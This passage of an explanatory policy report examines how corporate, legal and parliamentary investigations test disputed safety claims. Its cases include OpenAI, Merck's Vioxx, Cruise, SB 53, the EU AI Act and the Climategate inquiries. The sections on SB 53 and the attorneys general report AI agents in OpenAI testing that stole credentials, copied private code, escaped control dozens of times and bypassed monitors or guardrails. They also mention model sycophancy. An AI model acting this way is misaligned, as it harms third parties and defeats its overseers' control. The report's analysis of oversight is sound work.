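The most relevant sentence for a dispute over safety data is that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Later reporting makes this less reassuring. Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote *The New Yorker*'s investigation, said that in late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also accused Altman in memos of deceiving colleagues about internal safety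 protocols.

These claims could be true without contradicting the summary. A director might think a product safe enough and still want to dismiss an executive who gave a false account of how it was approved. The summary describes the board's motives, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that WilmerHale had looked into safety complaints and found nothing, which OpenAI never claimed. Investigating Toner's complaint would have meant comparing what Altman told the directors with the safety panel's records, and the public cannot tell whether WilmerHale did this.

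A written report would probably settle the question, but OpenAI has not published one. When the review began, Bloomberg Law thought it unclear whether WilmerHale would produce a report. In its summary, OpenAI mentions only that the firm briefed the committee several times, and Mint reports that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. A full written report therefore probably does not exist, although the public evidence does not rule out an unpublished one. If there is none, even a future board would have to reconstruct WilmerHale's reasoning from notes and memories.

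Mint also reports that someone close to the inquiry said it had not found Altman to be a model of integrity. The remark is anonymous and second-hand, so it deserves limited weight. In May 2026 former directors criticised Altman's honesty while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026)). The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late and had known of the company's plans to create a for-profit arm (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The verdict therefore does not resolve the dispute about Altman's candour.

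### Merck and the Martin report

Merck sold Vioxx in the US from 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after a clinical trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The drug had been earning $2.5 billion a year. In November the board set up a special committee, which hired John Martin, a former federal judge. William Bowen, the director who led the committee, said the main question was whether senior people had "knowingly put people at risk in ways that they should not have done" (Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*).

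Martin and his colleagues found "no basis for such a claim" but criticised "poor judgment and errors", including public statements that played down the risks, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. Pharmaceutical Executive said Martin's report cleared the leadership of flagrant wrongdoing by blaming the sales team. Merck's committee announced that senior management had "acted with integrity".

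Bowen's question made an adverse finding hard to reach. Managers who published misleading trial results would avoid one if they sincerely believed in the drug or had never looked closely at the results.

There were already reasons to ask about the data. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* describes how Garret FitzGerald, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, found in a 1997 Merck-funded study that Vioxx interfered with a blood-thinning hormone, and then had to resist requests to tone down his conclusion. The *New England Journal of Medicine* later decided that the manuscript of a major Vioxx trial had misrepresented heart problems and strokes, and that Merck had known of additional cases before publication. The journal asked the authors for a correction, according to a notice accompanying Pink Sheet's *Merck's Vioxx Conduct Receives Passing Grade In Review By Outside Firm*.

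In 2008, two papers in the medical journal *JAMA* used Merck documents from litigation to examine how Vioxx research had been reported. Ross and colleagues described how Merck employees or hired writers had prepared articles that academic scientists then put their names to. Psaty and Kronmal examined trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. They reported that a 2001 Merck analysis had found significantly more deaths among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo, and that Merck had not promptly shared this analysis with the regulator or the public. Merck disputed the papers.

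Neither paper proves that a senior manager knowingly endangered patients, so Martin's answer to Bowen's question could still be right. The committee's broader claim about integrity is harder to accept. Limited access probably doesn't explain the difference, because the court noted in 2007 that Martin could see the same employees and materials as the patients' lawyers. The *JAMA* papers examined whether doctors and regulators had received a fair account of the research. That question would be more useful in most disputes over AI safety data, because a developer can mislead its readers without anyone intending harm.

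Merck's critics also doubted Martin's independence. Merck paid about $22 million for the work. Nobody directly asked the legal team's members whether they had conflicts of interest with Merck, though one partner said that their professional ethics would require them to raise any (Claims Journal (2006)). Jay Gould, a securities lawyer not involved in the case, told the Los Angeles Times that the result was unsurprising because lawyers like Martin are "not paid to be impartial". Martin cited the report's 1,700 pages as evidence of independence, but length mainly shows effort. Bowen made a better argument, saying that he and Martin had worked together on an earlier corporate investigation that produced unfavourable findings.

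The patients suing Merck wanted to check the report against the interview notes and drafts behind it. They argued that the report was mainly publicity, noting that Merck had released it less than a week before a trial and that Debevoise had hired public relations firms. Merck replied that the investigation was meant to help the board respond to shareholder demands, lawsuits and government inquiries. In March 2007, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana agreed with Merck, holding that the work-product doctrine protected the notes and drafts and that publishing the final report had not removed this protection. The judge said he would have to reconsider if Merck used the report to support its case in the lawsuit.

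This ruling puts a company in an awkward position if it wants the public to trust such a report. Merck told the public that the report was the result of an independent investigation, while arguing in court that it had commissioned the work with litigation in mind. Both claims can be true, but readers had to take Martin's account of the interviews on trust. Under the same reasoning, an AI developer could publish a detailed report on a disputed system card and withhold what its engineers told the lawyers.

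### The case for and against

Investigations commissioned by the company can be fast, which matters when a developer may replace the disputed model within the year. Quinn Emanuel and WilmerHale each finished in about three months, though Martin took 20. A company can also tell its employees to cooperate, and can give investigators access to its chat messages and internal databases without a legal fight. Prosecutors credited Cruise with sharing information they could not otherwise have obtained, and with giving them some privileged documents under a limited waiver.

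Boards sometimes want the truth even when it hurts their managers. Cruise's board had good reason to find out why the California DMV had lost confidence in the company, because Cruise could not operate driverless cars in the state without a permit. Quinn Emanuel severely criticized the executives, and much of the senior leadership had left before the report came out. The firm also quoted an employee's text message saying that the company's "leaders have failed us", which a firm that only wanted to please the people in charge would be unlikely to do.

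The main objection is that the client chooses the question and controls the release of the findings. Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had disclosed, but expressly did not examine whether its cars were safe. WilmerHale examined a boardroom dispute, and Martin mainly asked what managers knew. Each question was legitimate, but none of the three investigations could support a general claim that the company's safety information was reliable.

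Companies do not fully control the release of these reports, because outsiders can put pressure on them. An administrative law judge at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, ordered Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its request for a settlement. The criminal prosecutors later counted publication in the company's favour. The report Merck released was favourable to the company. OpenAI published only a summary, and no order like the one Cruise received is publicly known. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with companies publishing in full when somebody requires it or the findings help them. A board that wanted more trust could promise, before it knew the findings, to publish the report.

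A law firm also has limited technical expertise. Lawyers could find out who approved a developer's reading of its safety framework, but they would struggle to judge whether a test's scoring program was too lenient. Adding a technical firm helps only if it can check the data. Exponent, the engineering consultancy that studied the Cruise collision, relied on data from Cruise and wrote that it could not guarantee they were accurate or complete. An institution can also commission scientists, as Bell Labs did in 2002 over disputed physics results and Stanford University's trustees did over their president's research.

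## Investigations with legal powers

A public authority or court can take some control of an investigation away from the company by demanding records and penalising false answers. As of late 2026, several bodies have these powers over AI developers, though lawmakers wrote few of the rules with disputed system cards in mind.

| Who | What they can demand | What they need first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
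| European Commission | Documents, answers and access to the model | A question about compliance, or a suspected systemic risk | Mainly covers models on the EU market |
| State attorney general | Documents and testimony | A suspected breach of state law | Needs a court's help if the company resists |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony | A suspected unfair or deceptive practice | Slow, and largely confidential |
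| Private plaintiff | Documents and sworn testimony | A lawsuit that survives early attempts to dismiss it | Usually stops if the parties settle |

### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains the most complete set of powers. It covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has been able to use the powers described here since 2 August 2026.

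Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Even without an alert, the Commission can use Article 91 to require a developer to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If this information is not enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

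Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for refusing access to the model, or for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The penalty for incomplete information comes close to a ban on selective reporting, but it covers only what a developer tells the Commission. A company that published a one-sided system card could therefore avoid a fine for incomplete information by answering fully when officials asked.

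Article 92 is well suited to re-running a disputed test, provided the developer still has the right version of the model. A re-run would not show what staff knew when they wrote the card, so the Commission would also need to request internal messages under Article 91. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is uncertain how far these powers would apply to an event like the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

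### California's SB 53

California's law began with a group of experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a stricter bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose their safety practices and others independently check them. The legislature kept more of the disclosure than of the independent checks. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the concessions that the bill's sponsors made to opponents. They gave up independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

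SB 53 bars developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Publishing an inflated score on a biological weapons test could easily violate the first ban. Publishing a false figure for how often a model refuses rude requests probably would not, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

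There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest executive who published a score without checking it might fail the reasonableness condition. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that its reading of an ambiguous rule met both conditions. The exception applies only to statements. SB 53 separately requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a company could describe its conduct honestly and still violate the law.

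The $1 million per-violation cap is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Developers also write the rules that the state enforces. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, compared the company's Preparedness Framework with the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and EU rules. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on evaluations, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The newer one also largely concerns released models, whereas the older one covers internal use. If only the newer framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break several older promises without risking a penalty for non-compliance.

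Under one provision, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An attorney general investigating the developer would therefore know roughly what to ask for.

SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's requirements. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which the federal research misconduct rules do not require. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the sponsors removed contractors from it. Winshell (2025) criticised these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower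 Protections*. An engineer in another team who noticed a false score would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a public body.

SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the relevant authority. It does not name outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. The law would therefore have done little to help the OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs in October 2026 if the reason was what they had told an evaluator.

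### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The definitions in the assembly analysis explain why. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to a model's weights each count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and copied private code, but nobody has reported any such harm.

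It is less clear whether the last category applies. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so a prosecutor might argue that the exception doesn't cover evading OpenAI's own controls. It would still be hard to prove that the evasion materially increased catastrophic risk.

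Legislators chose this narrow scope. A late amendment limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm, which excludes many of the near misses that would be most useful to learn from. The public can't see the incident reports that developers file, because the law exempts them from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a summary each year from January 2027, but it can include only anonymised and aggregated information.

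In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request, though he found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of the law. The legislative session was almost over, and no such amendment appears to have passed by late November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure.

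### Laws that require or support audits

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but is stricter in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

Illinois's legislature has gone further on verification by passing SB 315, which would require an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices every year. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) called this the first such requirement in the country and reported in June that Governor JB Pritzker planned to sign it. The auditors would check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a company with a vague framework would find the audit easier to pass. The auditors'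 working papers could still be valuable in a later dispute, because they would contain an outsider's record of the data from before any accusation.

California returned to the subject in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits that can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A framework for audits is weaker than a requirement to undergo them, but the registry might still help whoever later has to find investigators without ties to the developer.

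### Attorneys general and the FTC

State attorneys general can investigate an AI developer without an AI law, because every state has a law against deceptive business practices. In California, for example, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of that month. He sued on 16 November, saying that OpenAI had not answered his office's detailed questions (the sequence is from the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The title page of his complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, and does not mention SB 53.

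Part of the dispute is about how many incidents occurred. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the company says it has briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The state cites a June intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal as a counterexample.

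Mother Jones cites a much larger figure from Axios, which reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models bypassed monitors or guardrails, most of them neither public nor known to have caused tangible harm. The two figures could both be right if OpenAI defines "loss of control" narrowly, so an investigator would need its definition as well as its list.

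The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant, though the court might count misleading statements separately. The other remedies matter more. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct. No court has ruled on the allegations.

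Other states have used weaker and stronger tools. On 3 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve 11 classes of records, including those on the unreleased model, earlier intrusions, internal reviews, public statements, and staff complaints about safeguards (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it can do so safely. The letter does not compel OpenAI to hand anything over. Its main legal effect is to put the company on notice, since a court could penalise it for destroying relevant records afterwards. Sending such a letter takes little effort and helps protect evidence while officials decide what to do next.

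In June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general had already subpoenaed OpenAI about its effects on users. The subjects range from advertising to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI the same month. His case is closer to a dispute over safety data because it alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Uthmeier has since asked for a temporary order to bar OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*).

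The attorneys general of California and Delaware have extra leverage over OpenAI. When they allowed it to restructure in 2025, they obtained 20 concessions, including a requirement that its directors consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can also stop a model's release. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that this committee has dedicated staff. The attorneys general could ask about its staffing without first proving that OpenAI had misled consumers.

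At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It is running an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the inquiry as the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Myrow notes that such inquiries can take years.

A state may also have mixed motives. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this funding helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but a government that depends on a company's success has financial ties that would worry people if a private investigator had them.

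### Private lawsuits

A private plaintiff has no subpoena power before suing, but once a case gets past the early stages, each side must normally give the other relevant documents and let its witnesses answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery applies in government lawsuits too, and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that in California's case it could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". A settlement would probably prevent much of that material from coming out.

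Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI shows that discovery and testimony can reveal how a developer handles safety internally, but may not settle whether it misled anyone. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed. The public learned this from a case about something else. Faegre Drinker points out that the court decided the case on the suit's timing, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had misled Musk.

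The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose have asked a court to block ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, until an independent third party has evaluated it. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in November to halt further AI development. The nonprofits' demand is much broader than the parents' and would not require the court to examine any particular test result.

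Developers can use the same powers against their critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project in its litigation with Musk. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, and he called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was looking for conflicts of interest and links to competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, an employee thinking of contacting a watchdog now has to consider that the company might one day read the messages.

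### The White House accord and a standing board

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. It commits the companies to "robust internal controls", but it is voluntary, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* explains. The accord gives nobody the power to demand records or impose a fine. But if a company falsely told customers that it was keeping these commitments, an attorney general or the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive.

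The US has no permanent body for investigating AI incidents. The nearest equivalent was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that reviewed major cybersecurity failures until the Trump administration cut it in January 2025. The board had no subpoena power, but its 2024 review of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service dealt with a problem very similar to a disputed system card. The review criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public statement about the cause uncorrected for months.

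In 2016, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed a national board for algorithms modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of civil lawsuits for damages. Excluding them encourages companies to be frank, but victims have to prove their cases separately. A permanent AI board could keep technical staff and secure computers ready, whereas an attorney general may have to assemble a team after records have started to disappear. The board would need explicit authority to examine misleading safety claims, because many of them do not involve an accident.

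### Cost, secrecy and technical capacity

Developers object that overlapping laws are expensive to follow. Bommasani and colleagues partly agree, and describe harmonisation between states as critical to reducing the burden. Investigations can overlap too, since the FTC and several groups of states have taken an interest in OpenAI. Agencies could reduce the cost by agreeing on one preserved set of records. Cost is a weaker argument against investigating a specific charge, because investigators can limit their demands to the tests and documents in dispute.

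Secrecy is a more serious concern, since safety records can contain both trade secrets and instructions for attackers. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publicly disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). An investigator, by contrast, can examine a record without publishing it, and a judge can restrict who sees documents in a lawsuit. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason to handle records carefully than to withhold them from investigators.

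Governments may also lack people who can understand what they receive. Bonta's office announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). By early 2026 it was building expertise through an AI oversight and accountability programme, Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports. A small team could probably check whether a published score matches the logs. Judging whether thousands of agent transcripts show a loss of control would take far more people, or software that the investigators trusted to read the transcripts.

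## Setting the terms of reference

Terms of reference, also called a remit, set out in writing the questions investigators must answer, the period and records they cover, and the powers they have. The convening body (whoever appoints the investigators and can end their work) usually writes them. Even careful investigators can fail to establish whether a charge is true if nobody asks them to examine it. In 2010, for example, three British inquiries reported on the same leaked climate science emails, and only one found fault with the graph at the centre of the affair.

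### The Climatic Research Unit emails

In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody copied about 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia (UEA) and put them online. CRU had only three full-time academics, but it compiled one of the world's main temperature records and used tree rings to estimate temperatures from before thermometers existed. Critics said the emails showed CRU scientists manipulating data, keeping opposing papers out of print and dodging requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to records held by public bodies.

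The most notorious email was about a graph for the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency. Tree growth had followed measured temperatures until about 1960 and then lagged behind them. In November 1999 Phil Jones, CRU's director at the time of the leak, wrote that he had used a colleague's "trick" of adding real temperatures to each series, in one case from 1961 "to hide the decline". The graph joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring data without making this clear.

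The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee investigated on its own initiative and published *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010). The University of East Anglia (UEA) set up the other two inquiries. Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, chaired the one that produced the *Report of the International Panel*. Sir Muir Russell led the longest of the three, which Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) published as *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*.

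| | Commons committee | Oxburgh panel | Russell review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing body | Parliament; the committee chose its own questions | UEA, in consultation with the Royal Society | UEA's vice-chancellor |
| Main question | What did the leak mean for the integrity of research, and was Russell's remit adequate? | Was CRU's published research honest? | Did CRU's scientists behave properly? |
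| Members | 14 MPs | Seven scientists | Five, after one resignation |
| Evidence | 58 submissions and one hearing | 11 papers and interviews at CRU | The emails, about 100 submissions, interviews and a new temperature analysis |
| Time | Ten weeks | About a month | Seven months |
| On the 1999 graph | No case to answer on dishonesty | No mention | Misleading |

### The Commons committee

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which Phil Willis chaired, had to finish before Parliament ended for a general election, and said it would have preferred a wider inquiry into the science of global warming if it had had more time. It came closest to testing CRU's results when it asked how independent the other two main temperature datasets were. It concluded that two American groups had found similar warming using methods they had devised themselves. Jones told the committee that the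 groups might share much of their raw data, so this finding supports CRU's calculations more than the measurements behind them. The committee also pointed to two satellite datasets that agreed with CRU and used entirely different data.

On the graph, the committee decided that "hide the decline" was shorthand for discarding data known to be wrong. CRU scientists had discussed the tree-ring problem in several papers, including one in *Nature*, and the committee thought this "clearly refutes" the allegation of a conspiracy to hide it. That is a good answer to the charge that CRU hid the problem from other scientists, but people who saw only the WMO's graph would not have known the problem existed.

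Graham Stringer, a Labour MP on the committee, challenged this finding and proposed saying instead that the committee had not taken enough evidence to reach a final conclusion. Only five of the 14 members attended the meeting that approved the report, and his proposal lost by three votes to one. The committee said it expected the Oxburgh panel to address the matter.

### The Oxburgh panel

Oxburgh's colleagues were Huw Davies of ETH Zürich, Kerry Emanuel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Lisa Graumlich of the University of Arizona, David Hand of Imperial College London, and Herbert Huppert and Michael Kelly of Cambridge. Critics objected mainly to Oxburgh because, as president of the Carbon Capture and Storage Association and chairman of a renewable energy company, he had ties to businesses that might gain from climate policy. He had also been an oil company executive, as Johnston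 (2010) mentions in *Panel rules out malpractice by climate scientists*, so his background did not suggest bias in only one direction.

The panel had to judge whether the conclusions of the research were an honest and scientifically justified interpretation of the data. It wrote that it "was not concerned with the question of whether the conclusions" were correct. At least three members read each of 11 peer-reviewed papers, and the panel spent about 15 person-days at the university questioning CRU's staff. It reported no evidence of deliberate malpractice and added that it would probably have detected any. However, it found the researchers "slightly disorganised" and was surprised that they had not worked closely with professional statisticians in a field so dependent on statistics.

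The WMO graph was not among the 11 papers. The panel did regret that presentations of CRU's work "by the IPCC and others" sometimes neglected to highlight the mismatch between tree rings and thermometers. (The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the UN body that assesses climate research.) The "others" included CRU, because its director had supplied the WMO graph. But the panel found no such fault in the papers it had read and did not pursue the point.

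How those papers were chosen is also disputed. The panel's report says they were selected on the Royal Society's advice, but not who selected them, and adds that CRU agreed they were a fair sample. Montford's *Climategate Inquiries*, a critique for a campaign group that had attacked CRU, says the Royal Society let CRU suggest the papers. The Commons report partly supports him, recording that UEA, in consultation with the Royal Society, had proposed publications cited in the university's own evidence to Parliament. Panel members could and did ask for other material. Even so, an institution under investigation had helped to choose the evidence, and it would naturally suggest its best work first.

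### The Russell review

UEA gave Russell "complete freedom" to develop his terms of reference and choose his team. Under the final terms, he was to search the emails and "any other information held at CRU" for evidence that data had been manipulated or suppressed, review how the unit handled data and peer review, check its compliance with information law, and recommend improvements.

His team consisted of Geoffrey Boulton, Peter Clarke, David Eyton and James Norton. A fifth member, Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, resigned on the day of the launch because an interview he had given to Chinese radio raised doubts about his impartiality. Critics then called for Boulton to leave, but he stayed. He had worked in UEA's School of Environmental Sciences, which includes CRU, full-time from 1968 to 1980 and part-time until 1986. The Independent Climate Change Email Review's *about the review*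 page stated that no member had any links to CRU. That may have been literally true, but it left out Boulton's 18 years at the university, which he had disclosed at the launch.

Russell's team interviewed CRU and UEA staff and two IPCC editors, but none of CRU's critics. It reasoned that fairness requires a hearing only for people who may face adverse findings. This overlooks that interviews also help investigators learn where the evidence might be. The Register's *Climategate* (2011) overstates the problem by saying that neither UEA inquiry tried to interview the people the emails were about. Both inquiries questioned CRU's scientists.

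Russell and colleagues concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt, but that both CRU and UEA had consistently failed to be open enough. To test the charge of tampering with temperature data, the team downloaded weather station records from their original sources and analysed them itself. The warming trend hardly depended on which stations the team chose or whether it used adjusted data. The team found no subversion of peer review in the three cases it examined in detail.

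On the WMO graph, the review found that cutting off a series or joining it to another was not wrong in itself, but that CRU should have explained both steps in the graph, its caption or the text. Without that explanation, the graph was misleading. The allegation was that Jones *intended* to mislead. The review did not settle that question in this finding, though its general conclusion about honesty implies that he did not. The WMO had published the graph ten years earlier, so Russell had no better access to it than the other two inquiries. He differed from them in listing the specific allegations, including this one, and working through them.

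### Whether anyone examined the science

UEA had led people to expect more than the Oxburgh panel delivered. In February 2010 the university announced "an additional assessment considering the science itself". On 1 March its vice-chancellor, Edward Acton, told the Commons committee he was about to name the chair of a panel that would "reassess the science and make sure there is nothing wrong". The committee therefore left the science to the panel, but the panel then said it was not concerned with whether CRU's conclusions were correct. Russell also offered "no opinion" on the validity of the scientific work.

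The committee had warned in March that gaps between UEA's two inquiries could undermine the whole process. After the election, a new committee returned to the subject and questioned Russell, Acton and another senior UEA official, Trevor Davies. UK Parliament's *University climate research* (2010) lists the hearing for 27 October. The new committee reported in January 2011.

UK Parliament's *Report published* (2011) summarises the committee's main complaint, that the panel's purpose appeared to change from examining the integrity of the science to examining that of the scientists. Climate Audit's *Sci Tech Committee Again* (2011), a post on the blog of CRU's persistent critic Stephen McIntyre, quotes the report's most important paragraphs. In them, the MPs say the most reasonable reading of UEA's statements was that the panel would also examine the quality of the science. Oxburgh had told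 them that UEA "really wanted something within a month", which they thought could suggest that the panel was not wholly independent. He also told them that CRU could not accurately reproduce all of its older results. Davies replied that its scientists could do so given a few weeks. The MPs said they would have expected the panel to do exactly this sort of checking.

The committee still decided that it was time to accept the recommendations and "move on". Stringer's colleagues rejected the much harsher ending he proposed, that three investigations had left people "without a clear understanding of whether or not the CRU science is compromised".

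Others praised the inquiries. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics called Oxburgh's investigation "rigorous" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oxburgh report on UEA Climatic Research Unit*. Gavin and Mike (2010) described Russell's as "surprisingly thorough" in *The Muir Russell report*, published on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. The praise for Russell is easier to defend, because his team recomputed a disputed result and Oxburgh's panel did not.

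Stringer's paragraph was right about the panel but too sweeping about the science. Russell's temperature analysis and the agreement between datasets were real tests of CRU's best-known work, and it passed. The tree-ring research had less scrutiny of this kind. The panel read the papers and questioned their authors, which may be enough to catch a dishonest scientist, but it did not rebuild the results from the raw data.

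A broad remit doesn't guarantee a thorough investigation, as the dispute over deleted emails showed. In some of the leaked messages, the sender encouraged colleagues to delete correspondence. In March 2010 the first committee asked either Russell or the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act, to settle whether CRU had broken the law. Russell's terms of reference clearly covered the subject. His team found evidence that staff might have deleted emails to keep them from future requests, but it did not establish whether they had. Acton later assured MPs that the emails still existed and that the people in question denied deleting them, but the MPs found this spoken assurance unsatisfactory.

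Climate Audit argues that Acton's assurance contradicts UEA's answer to a later information request, in which the university said it no longer held four email attachments. Both statements could be true if UEA had kept the emails but lost the attachments. An inventory of the records would have shown whether that had happened.

### METR's review of gpt-oss

A narrow remit is much less of a problem when everyone can see its limits. In 2025 METR reviewed part of OpenAI's safety testing for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. Anyone could retrain the model for harmful purposes once the weights were public, so OpenAI retrained it that way itself to see whether it would reach the "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR looked at whether OpenAI's method was good enough to answer this question.

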